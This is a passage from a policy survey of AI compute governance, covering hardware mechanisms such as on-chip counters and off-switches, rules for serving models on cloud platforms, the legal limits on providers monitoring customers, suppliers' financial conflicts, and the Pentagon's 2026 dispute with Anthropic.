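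Petrie and colleagues were confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expected early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. Strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari adds that concentrating enforcement in one processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all the AI chip's traffic through another device would slow the chip.

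### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing compute on a four-point scale. The ratings are based on published research, not hardware tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms belong in more than one row because their simple versions are closer to use than their secure ones.

| Readiness | What the rating means | Examples |
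|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A production system or working prototype exists | Export controls, physical inspections, cloud billing records |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software location checks, chip registries |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | On-chip counting, off-switches, FlexHEG, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
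| Speculative | A concept without a clear path to construction | Training runs that need several governments' electronic approval, chips with built-in limits on networking |

Ansari's main finding is that on-chip counting, proof of training and enforcement built into hardware are the mechanisms an international treaty would need most, but they are also the least mature. The mechanisms ready today mostly provide monitoring or administrative control.

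Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take about 4 more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated for much longer than that, so the new chips could come into wide use just as controlling a few manufacturers stops being enough to enforce the requirement.

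A domestic safeguard requirement might be workable before the most secure hardware designs are ready. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for use where companies cooperate, and reserving sealed guarantee processors for international verification. Ansari also argues that the hardware only needs to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspection does, rather than withstand every attack. That standard seems reasonable for a large American developer, which could not easily alter 100,000 chips without any of its staff reporting it. It seems less adequate against a foreign intelligence service, which has better laboratories and less to fear from exposure.

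### An internationally agreed halt

Some people want to use hardware controls to stop frontier training altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt all training worldwide above a compute threshold. The plan's technical measures include caps on operations and offline licensing. It would also trace chips and their users through registries and know-your-customer checks. Its regulatory measures are export controls and limits on chip production.

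They chose compute as the trigger because tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, whereas a compute limit applies before the model exists. Like Egan and Heim, they want regular reviews of the limit as algorithms improve. An expert panel would lower the limit when a new model matched the previous best with less compute.

A halt is easier to enforce through hardware than a safeguard requirement in one way. An inspector enforcing a limit on the size of training runs needs to know how much compute each run used, but not how the developer filters answers or checks its users. It would still be difficult to distinguish training from serving, unless the halt covers both.

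Timing is a serious problem for the proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. On Aarne and colleagues' timetable, the on-chip caps would not be in wide use until years later. An earlier halt would have to rely on registries, inspections and export controls. Yet Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that their plan, like a tripod, is liable to collapse if any of its three parts is missing. They also say they do not assume that the technology or the political will is in place.

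### Back doors, lost sales and old chips

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company post in August 2025 that building kill switches or back doors into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in and damage trust in American technology. Days earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

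The objection is stronger against some mechanisms than others. A location check lets a chip prove roughly where it is, but does not by itself let anyone control the chip. Reber himself distinguished optional software that the customer controls from a switch built into the hardware. A renewable allowance is a remote off-switch, and its supporters can only try to limit the danger. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can look for flaws. In Petrie's off-switch, the chips hold only public keys, so a thief who took one apart could not use it to forge licences. Attackers would still have reason to steal the regulator's private key, and anyone who blocked the regulator's licensing system could stop the chips.

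Even with open designs, Washington could shut down data centres in any country that used the chips if it alone issued the licences. This is the political part of the Chinese complaint, and Ansari considers it the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of any technical problem. Petrie and colleagues suggested that certain operations should need approval from all or most of a group of governments. Nobody has built a prototype of such a system, or settled what should happen when one of the governments fails to respond.

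Nvidia also warns about lost sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent under them. Those controls banned sales, though, so the figures are weak evidence of how many buyers a location check would deter. A reliable check might help exports, because the Commerce Department could approve sales to countries that it now suspects of passing chips on. While memory for AI chips remains scarce, Nvidia can probably sell any chips that one buyer refuses to another. Lost sales are a greater concern in the long run, and with off-switches. Foreign buyers who distrust off-switches have a reason to support manufacturers outside American control (a later section considers how far this has gone), and every customer who leaves weakens the chokepoint on which the approach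 depends.

Chips already in data centres pose a different problem, since nobody can add new circuits to them. Growth in chip sales partly solves it. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and every new chip has the required feature from a certain date, then after *t* years the share of all computing power ever sold that has the feature is:

share = 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ

That gives 60 percent after one year, 84 percent after two and 97 percent after four.

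The old chips could still do what they can do now. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 100,000 of them, half a percent, could repeat the Grok 4 training run in five months. Requirements built into new chips would therefore do little to stop a developer that was content with a model of that size, and better algorithms would make such models more capable each year.

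## The case for governing the serving of models instead of their training

A developer that already has enough chips to train a capable model can ignore conditions on new chips. But it still has to serve the model before most people can use it, and some researchers would attach the safeguard requirement to serving.

Supporters of governing serving argue that misuse happens at inference. Stored weights don't help anyone make a weapon until someone sends a request and gets an answer. The same weights may answer both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, and no one can tell the two apart during training. A regulator who oversees serving can also check that filters and account monitoring exist, whereas a condition on training would secure only a promise to add them.

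A serving rule also applies no matter where a model was developed. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added six open-weight models to Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). All six came from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. An American condition on training would have had little power over those companies, but a condition on serving could cover every request Amazon handles for their models.

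The most detailed version of the position is in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the survey of hardware mechanisms described in the previous section.

### Three ways a finished model gains ability

Ansari argues that rules based on training compute miss three sources of ability that appear after training.

One is extra computing at inference. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. If it succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

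chance of success = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 50 attempts, the same weights reach 92 percent. The gain depends on recognising the right answer. Somebody breaking into a computer can test whether each attempt works, while somebody following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out. Ansari notes that such methods sometimes use about as much computing as a small training run.

A model can also gain capabilities from "scaffolding", software that gives it tools, a memory and the ability to work through a task in repeated steps. Scaffolding can turn a model of modest ability into a powerful agent. The company that builds the scaffolding is often not the one that trained the model, so the model developer's tests before release may not cover the combination.

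The third is compression. Developers can now fit abilities that used to need a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. This weakens the case for training thresholds, but also for serving rules, because a model on somebody's own computer has no host to apply them. Ansari's ratings cover only models served by major commercial providers.

Ansari concludes from these premises that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. That is fair if it means that other things also matter. But developers keep increasing their training compute, which they probably would not do if it added little capability. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

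### What the training thresholds leave out

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. President Biden's order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari found that neither these rules nor Britain's non-statutory approach attaches any obligation to inference computing. A developer could use a hundred times more computing for each answer without crossing either threshold. It could also stay below a training threshold by using more computing for inference instead of training.

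The EU's duties on developers continue after a training run ends, although Ansari describes the duties as falling at that point. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it, to assess and reduce systemic risks from its use as well as its development, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and tampering. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users.

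European law governs models after release, but training compute remains the main test of which models it covers. The duties fall on the company that puts the model on the market and do not require a particular filter or identity check. Ansari cites Kontosis, who found that the Act leaves responsibility for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved.

### Twenty mechanisms and the evidence for them

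Ansari assembled 27 candidate mechanisms for governing inference and kept the 20 that were distinct from one another and had at least one academic source and some evidence from vendors. The vendor evidence came from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock as of May 2026. Ansari then rated each mechanism's readiness on the same four-point scale as in the hardware survey.

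| Purpose | Commercial basis in production | Not yet in production |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting the text each request uses; separate counts for hidden reasoning and stored text; records of the region serving a request; account identity and request tracing | Classifying work by which parts of a model it activates (near-term); measuring energy and cost per request (speculative) |
| Verification | Signed records of an agent's use of tools; reports of capability tests; records of sources retrieved; visible reasoning | Attestation from a sealed computing environment (near-term); cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer (both require research) |
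| Enforcement | Access licences; output filters; limits on where a model runs; limits on the rate of requests; rules for agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; suspension and shutdown | None |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including all seven for enforcement, build on commercial technology already in production. In the hardware survey, by contrast, enforcement built into chips was among the least mature categories.

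The rating sets a low bar, however, because it requires only that at least one major provider sells or operates the underlying feature. Ansari states that it does not certify the feature as a finished regulatory tool. Account identity means knowing which account sent a request, which falls well short of a bank's customer checks. Reports of capability tests depend on the honesty of whoever produces them, since none of the vendors signs the results cryptographically. Ansari also confirmed the vendors' features by searching for keywords, without reading every source in full. For Amazon, the source was a single manual of about 4,800 pages.

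An engineer from outside the field tested Ansari's readiness ratings by rating seven randomly chosen mechanisms without seeing the original scores. The engineer gave the same rating on five and was one step more cautious on the other two, signed tool use and visible reasoning. The weighted kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74. The unweighted kappa, which ignores how far apart the ratings are, was 0.53. Changing a single rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. These results modestly support the readiness ratings. Nobody repeated Ansari's assessment of how well the mechanisms withstand opponents, which matters more for safeguards.

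Even a mature mechanism such as output filtering can differ a great deal between companies. Ansari found that Amazon sells output filtering as a layer that customers configure, while Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that a customer's software must call separately, and Google lets customers set blocking levels for four categories of harm. A law that required only "an output filter" would treat all four as equivalent, so a minimum standard would have to specify what the filter must block and who may turn it off.

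### Which opponents the mechanisms can handle

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms against opponents in four roles: the developer, the deployer that runs the model for others, the user, and the "fine-tuner" who retrains a finished model. The ratings cover opponents with three levels of resources, the highest being those of a state. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considered adequate against users and deployers.

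| Opponent | Low resources | Medium resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against a state-level deployer, mostly because a state can run the model on its own machines, outside the platform that applies the controls. The other three (sealed-environment attestation, signed tool use and rate limits) offer partial protection.

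The deployer row matters more for a minimum standard, because the least careful developer often serves its own model. A company able to train a frontier model presumably has at least medium resources, and Ansari considered only attestation and signed tool use adequate at that level. None of the four vendors offers attestation for ordinary inference requests, and a signature on a tool call shows that nobody has altered the call, not that a filter was running. Ansari rated output filtering itself inadequate against such a deployer, who can switch it off.

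The existing tools therefore help a willing company control its users, but an unwilling company would need outside pressure. Ansari suggests borrowing from drug regulation, in which authorities collect reports of harm from medicines after approving them. A regulator with a similar system for AI could learn about dangerous answers without relying on the deployer's account.

Qi and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, showed that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. A separate filter on the host's machines can survive this, because fine-tuning the model does not change the filter. Ansari nevertheless scored each mechanism as a whole, including the parts built into the model, and rated output filtering inadequate against fine-tuners with medium or greater resources. Ansari acknowledges that a regulator dealing with a hosting platform could reasonably rate output filtering higher.

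### When a check on training can replace a check on serving

Some mechanisms have similar versions for hardware and for inference. For example, a cloud provider can identify the customer who rents a training cluster, and a model platform can identify the one who sends requests. Ansari's "conditional substitution principle" describes when a regulator could choose either one and get comparable coverage.

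Regulating only training or only serving depends on two conditions. The activity that concerns the regulator must take place mostly at the regulated stage, and developers must have limited scope to replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse. If a dangerous ability can come only from a very large training run, identifying everyone who rents enough chips for such a run would catch the relevant developers. But a check on training would miss a developer who could get the same ability by running a smaller model many times. Similarly, a check on serving could miss a customer who moves some of the work into retraining a model.

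Ansari sorted the twenty mechanisms by how they relate to their hardware counterparts:

- Nine have a parallel on the hardware side, including customer identification, rate limits and shutdown. These are the ones a regulator could apply at either stage while both conditions hold.
- Three depend on evidence from the hardware: monitoring where inference takes place, restricting it to certain countries, and issuing a certificate for each answer. They become more important when the conditions fail, because training and inference both run on chips and a developer cannot avoid the chips by switching between them.
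- One, cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer, needs a different method from proof of training, so a regulator who wanted both would have to build both.
- Seven have no hardware counterpart, and the principle does not apply to them. Output filtering is in this group.

Ansari gives no figure for how much substitution is too much, which is the guidance a regulator applying the principle would most need. Elsewhere in the paper, Ansari calls substitution the dominant way of producing frontier capability today. If so, the second condition has already failed, and a regulator should not expect a check at one stage to cover both. A serving rule that depends on location also needs some way to establish where the chips are, such as the chip mechanisms in the previous section. No check on the size of a training run can replace filters.

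### What hosting platforms already require

Companies that host other developers' models handle each request, so they can filter and record it. Ansari compared four settings for governing inference by how many mechanisms could serve as a main means of control in each. Hosting platforms had the most with ten, followed by national regulators with seven, international agreements with five, and voluntary action by industry with one.

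Google already makes monitoring a condition of access to some models. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed in July 2026, requires customers to let Google keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days. Google may review them for misuse using automated tools or, where necessary, human reviewers. Resellers must impose equivalent terms on their own customers. The addendum covers all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and four families of OpenAI models, including GPT Astra. It covers certain other Claude models only when customers use them in Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work. Some projects can get an exemption, but only with the model developer's approval.

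For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only when an automated classifier flags something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. One version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work has fuller logging, but the records stay inside the customer's environment.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out similar rules. Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and checks it with automated classifiers, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt even from that. Amazon may suspend customers who break its terms or do not answer its questions.

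Amazon's filters are optional for at least some of the open-weight models it hosts. When it announced models from DeepSeek and the Qwen3 family, Amazon wrote that customers "can set up safeguards" such as its Guardrails product. It recommended them to prevent hallucinations (false statements by the model), not misuse.

Microsoft applies filters more widely. It says they cover every model it classes as "sold by Azure", its cloud service, except audio models. That class includes models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, so the filters cover some open-weight models. Customers can adjust how strict the filters are but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off, and only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. However, in the documentation for its older portal, Microsoft says customers can disable filtering on individual connections to a model. Microsoft also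 looks for patterns of abuse across requests and can limit or suspend a customer's access.

The filters were not designed around the most serious kinds of misuse. Microsoft's default categories include hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, attempts to bypass safeguards, and copying of protected material. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have no category of their own, although Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* includes weapons and terrorism in its definition of violence. A request for help finding a software flaw, however, might not look violent.

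Microsoft also hosts thousands of open-weight models on a service called Managed Compute, which gives each customer dedicated chips. The models come from Hugging Face's online library. The two firms check licences, look for untrusted code, scan the supporting software for security flaws, and test speed and compatibility (Hugging Face, 2026). None of these steps tests whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Microsoft has not evaluated the Hugging Face models against its own responsible-AI standards, and it leaves safety testing to the customer. Customers can add Microsoft's filtering for a separate charge. They can also deploy weights they trained elsewhere (Microsoft, 2026).

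Across the three companies, the most closely monitored models are those whose developers already take misuse seriously, and sometimes the developer insists on the monitoring. Anthropic, for instance, requires Google's customers to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records with it. The hosts ask much less of customers using open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor use themselves because the models don't run on their servers. This is close to the reverse of what a minimum standard needs. A government could correct it by requiring hosts to filter and monitor every model above a certain level of ability, which they could do largely with systems they already run.

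Such a rule would require hosts to read far more private text. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications and considers the law on it underdeveloped. Hosts would also have to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to cover, which Microsoft does not currently do for most of its catalogue.

### The reply from supporters of training controls

Supporters of training controls can accept most of this argument and still rely on the same companies for enforcement. Popular models mostly run in the large data centres that are also used for training, so Heim and colleagues wanted the duties they proposed for compute providers to cover both training and serving. Ansari agrees that the same companies allocate training clusters and serve inference requests, and that a cloud provider is a natural place to intervene in either.

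Conditions on training can also secure protections that rules on serving would impose too late, such as keeping hazardous data out of a model and guarding its weights before public release.

The argument for which companies to regulate is strong, but those companies sell two services, model hosting and chip rental. When Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, it handles the requests and can apply its own filter, but when it rents chips to Anthropic, Anthropic runs the serving software, and Amazon would need a regulator or an inspector to confirm that a filter was missing. A customer who wanted to avoid a hosting platform's filters could instead rent chips from the same company and run an open-weight model on them.

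Model platforms also serve thousands of businesses, compared with a few dozen customers for training. Many of these businesses pass answers on to their own users, and much of the traffic comes from software. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out how the customer checks proposed for training would operate under those conditions.

The reply holds only for serving many users, because running a single copy of a model takes far less computing. For example, according to Hugging Face, one standard configuration in Microsoft's catalogue runs a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one H100 chip.

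## The case against making infrastructure firms the enforcers

All the proposals so far would have private suppliers identify customers, keep records, filter requests or refuse service. Critics object that this could lead companies to search their customers' data unlawfully. They also point out that suppliers have large financial stakes in the developers they would police, and that officials could use the same powers against a developer they dislike.

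### When monitoring becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by a private company for its own reasons. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines when a cloud provider that monitors its customers would count as an agent of the government. If it did, its searches would have to meet the same standard as police searches, which usually means getting a warrant.

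The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a private company's search counts as a government search, so lower courts have made their own. Three federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Two others count it as a government search if the company performed a public function, the government compelled the search, or the two cooperated.

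Most of the useful cases concern images of child sexual abuse. In 2020 an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files for such images, because the law required Google to report the images it found but not to look for them. Another court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had its own business purpose for monitoring.

A provider would therefore probably remain a private party if it reported violations it already knew about, but probably not if it had to search training data for banned material. Lu found no public sign that the large providers examine the content of models their customers train. If they started just as a new law took effect, they could hardly claim to be doing so for business reasons.

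The same reasoning complicates rules for companies that host AI models. Google and Amazon already screen requests to some of the models they host, under their own terms, and courts would probably treat that as private conduct. If Congress required hosts to screen requests and report what they found, users could argue that the hosts had become government agents. A filter that blocks an answer without reporting anything would be easier to defend.

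Automated monitoring may also leave investigators needing a warrant to open the files it flags. Without a warrant, the government may repeat a private company's search but may not go further than the company did. If a provider's software flags a training run as suspicious and investigators open files that no employee has looked at, they may have exceeded the company's search. Two appeals courts have found that investigators went too far in comparable cases, while two others have allowed the searches. One of the stricter courts covers California and Washington state, where Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters.

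### What providers may hand over

Under the "third-party doctrine", the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to somebody else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records and dialled telephone numbers in the 1970s. The doctrine gives some legal support to the comparison between cloud providers and banks, because a record of chip-hours is more like a bank record than a private letter.

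The Court narrowed the doctrine in June 2026, after Lu's article appeared. In *Chatrie v. United States*, it held 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the majority compared this history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. Training data and weights fit that description well, though the older decisions on bank and telephone records still stand.

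Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to a person's Amazon purchases. If courts took that step, the government might also need a warrant to get records of computing purchases. That is not the law today, and a company renting 20,000 chips has a weaker claim to personal privacy than a person carrying a phone.

Lu also considered the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually let the government require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The table combines Lu's conclusions under both amendments.

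| What the government requires | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Permissible |
| Chip-hours and the time of a training run | Permissible |
| The provider's opinion on whether a model could help with cyberattacks | Open to challenge, because it calls for judgement and perhaps a look at private data |
| Encrypted training data or other content | Protected by the Fourth Amendment |
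| A tool that lets the provider decrypt customers' data | Probably unconstitutional, as compelled speech |

The last row is the least settled. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone, and Apple objected partly on First Amendment grounds. The FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts decided. Some scholars think purely functional code is not speech. Lu replies that a cloud provider's encryption also expresses the company's public commitment to privacy.

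The practical barriers to monitoring customers are at least as important as the constitutional ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt stored data, and customers of Amazon and Microsoft can hold the only keys. All three also sell confidential computing. In their contracts, Amazon promises not to access customers' content without consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft says it builds no back doors for governments. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

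A provider could ask customers to consent to inspection. Courts disagree about whether accepting standard terms of service counts as consent, partly because few people read them. One court found consent where the terms clearly stated that the company would actively assist law enforcement, but not where they only mentioned law enforcement in passing. A frontier developer's lawyers negotiate its contract line by line, so the developer could not plausibly claim that an inspection clause surprised it. It might still argue that its consent was not voluntary if the law required every provider to include the same clause.

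Heim and colleagues have a good reply to the privacy objection for their own scheme, which relies mostly on billing and usage data that providers already collect. Governments already use other companies in similar ways. Airlines, for example, must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases.

Lu likewise recommends limiting disclosure to objective measures of usage, and favours technology that could prove compliance without revealing anything else. But Lu acknowledges that the less regulators learn, the less useful the scheme becomes. A provider is on fairly firm legal ground when it checks identity, usage and a certificate, but not when it inspects a developer's data or filters, so a regulator would need its own legal power to inspect them.

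### What a provider would lose by cutting off a developer

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows how much its suppliers have at stake. It listed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, with some payments running until 2045. About $213.8 billion of this was subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that an amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of 30 September.

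Anthropic owes its cloud providers minimum payments even if it leaves the chips idle, but Sean points out that it pays only as the providers deliver the capacity. A provider that withheld capacity to enforce a safeguard would therefore presumably not be paid for it.

A supplier that interrupts service could also damage its customer's ability to pay later bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and that about 80 percent came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of those businesses can leave with little or no notice. The $70.7 billion due over 12 months is more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at the first-half rate. Its suppliers need it to keep growing quickly, and a long interruption would make that harder.

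Several suppliers are investors as well:

- Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report. There is also a credit facility that opens as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute, so withholding chips could hold up financing too.
- In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
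- Google committed $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, according to Armbruster, a guide for business customers. The guide put Amazon's stake at about $74 billion in March 2026.
- Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic also agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, AllMind reports.

Moving enforcement from cloud providers to chip makers would not remove the conflict, because of Nvidia's investment. An ordinary fine, such as the $500,000 penalty that changed American banks' behaviour in 1985, would also be trivial beside Amazon's $110 billion contract.

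A provider can also have reasons to enforce safeguards too harshly. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to Anthropic and develop competing models. Either could use a doubtful safeguard violation as an excuse to slow a rival, and could tell from usage records when the rival was training a large new model.

Developers that own their chips would escape this pressure. If a rule covered only outside customers, Google might have to cut off Anthropic, while nobody could cut off Google's own AI division. Extending the rule to internal use would leave Google to enforce it against itself. In either case, developers worried about losing their supply would have another reason to buy their own chips, and over time cloud providers would be able to enforce the rule against fewer of them.

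Supporters of the cloud approach can answer much of this by leaving providers very little to decide. If a regulator issues the certificates and orders the shutdowns, a provider's financial interest affects only whether it reports usage honestly and obeys, and both are easier to check than its judgment of a developer's safeguards. While chips are scarce, a provider may also lose less money by obeying than its contracts suggest, since it could rent the freed capacity to another customer. But nobody knows how long the shortage will last, so this is less reassuring for commitments that run until 2045.

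### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to refuse a customer. Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to rent their chips only to developers that met a safety standard the three companies had written. A developer they refused could accuse them of an illegal boycott, and the accusation would be more plausible because Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models.

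A provider acting alone would face less antitrust risk but could lose business to the others. A law that imposed the same duty on every provider would solve both problems, because none would need to make an agreement with its competitors.

Regulators were already concerned about the links between cloud providers and AI developers when Heim and colleagues published their proposal in 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority were each investigating them. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only the largest providers and customers running work that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

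A threshold that covers only a few companies addresses the worry that small companies would be overwhelmed by paperwork. It does less to address concerns about competition at the frontier, where the covered companies are also one another's suppliers, investors and rivals. If the government later lowered the threshold to include smaller developers, a fixed compliance cost could help the largest firms.

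### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented attempt to turn an AI developer's business partners against it began with an argument over safeguards. In late 2025, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these exceptions.

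After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on social media that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the post, taken literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest cloud customers.

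Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a law that allowed this, according to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026) by Rita Lin, a federal judge in California. In early March the Pentagon sent two letters under procurement law, formally naming Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Lin wrote that no American company had received that label before. The letter she reviewed gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal but did not state the facts behind the decision. Contractors usually get notice and a formal chance to respond before an ordinary ban.

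A government lawyer conceded in court on 24 March that the post had no legal force, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the concession had come 25 days after the post, and that many readers might have taken the post for a binding order. Another government lawyer told the court that Hegseth had no authority beyond the purchasing decisions the law covers, according to hearing notes published by Lawfare.

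Lin blocked the measures before her that month. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, citing a complaint in Pentagon records about the company's "hostile manner through the press". In August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

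The second letter rested on a different law, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from Defense Department work, which is far narrower than a ban on all commercial dealings.

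On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse wrote in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

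This is strong evidence that officials will try to isolate a developer for reasons unrelated to weak safeguards. They targeted Anthropic because it kept restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed. The episode is weaker evidence that the tactic works. In April, while Lin's injunction was in place, Google and Broadcom signed a new chip agreement with Anthropic, and Amazon made its latest investment in the company. The suppliers might have behaved differently if the law had already required them to cut off customers on a government order.

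### A cloud company's mistake

A cloud company can also cut off a customer without government pressure. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* that Railway, which hosts other businesses' software, had accused Google Cloud of suspending its account by mistake and causing a major outage. Google gave no warning, so Railway had no chance to contest the suspension before its service failed.

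Railway is not a frontier developer, and a provider would probably call a customer spending billions of dollars before suspending it. But a wrongful suspension would cost such a customer far more. If a law imposed heavy penalties on providers for serving a developer without a certificate but none for cutting off a developer that had one, providers would have reason to suspend service first and investigate afterwards.

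### Rules that could limit abuse

Supporters of enforcement through infrastructure firms can reply that these powers already exist. The Pentagon acted through procurement law, without a compute scheme, and providers can suspend customers under their own contracts. The government can also act directly against a developer. Wheatley (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House forced Anthropic to disable new frontier models after an abrupt export ban (a later section covers bills that would let the government block models). A law with clear limits might restrain officials more than current arrangements do.

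Suppliers sometimes restrain governments. In the *Chatrie* case, police first wanted unlimited data on 19 phones and settled for nine only because Google insisted. But a company risks much less by refusing police who are investigating a robbery than by refusing a government department that buys its services.

The reply works only if the new law actually limits officials. Providers that track every large customer and have tested procedures for switching them off would be able to carry out an abusive order more quickly. Four protections could reduce that danger, and each would have made a different part of these disputes less harmful.

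| Protection | Abuse it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Punishing a developer for its opinions | Officials can exploit vague wording or ignore the criteria |
| Court order before a shutdown | Acting suddenly on little evidence | Judges may defer to officials on national security |
| Appeal after a shutdown | Making a mistake permanent | The developer loses customers while it waits |
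| Independent certifiers | Letting officials or rival companies judge safeguards | Somebody must accredit and pay the certifiers |

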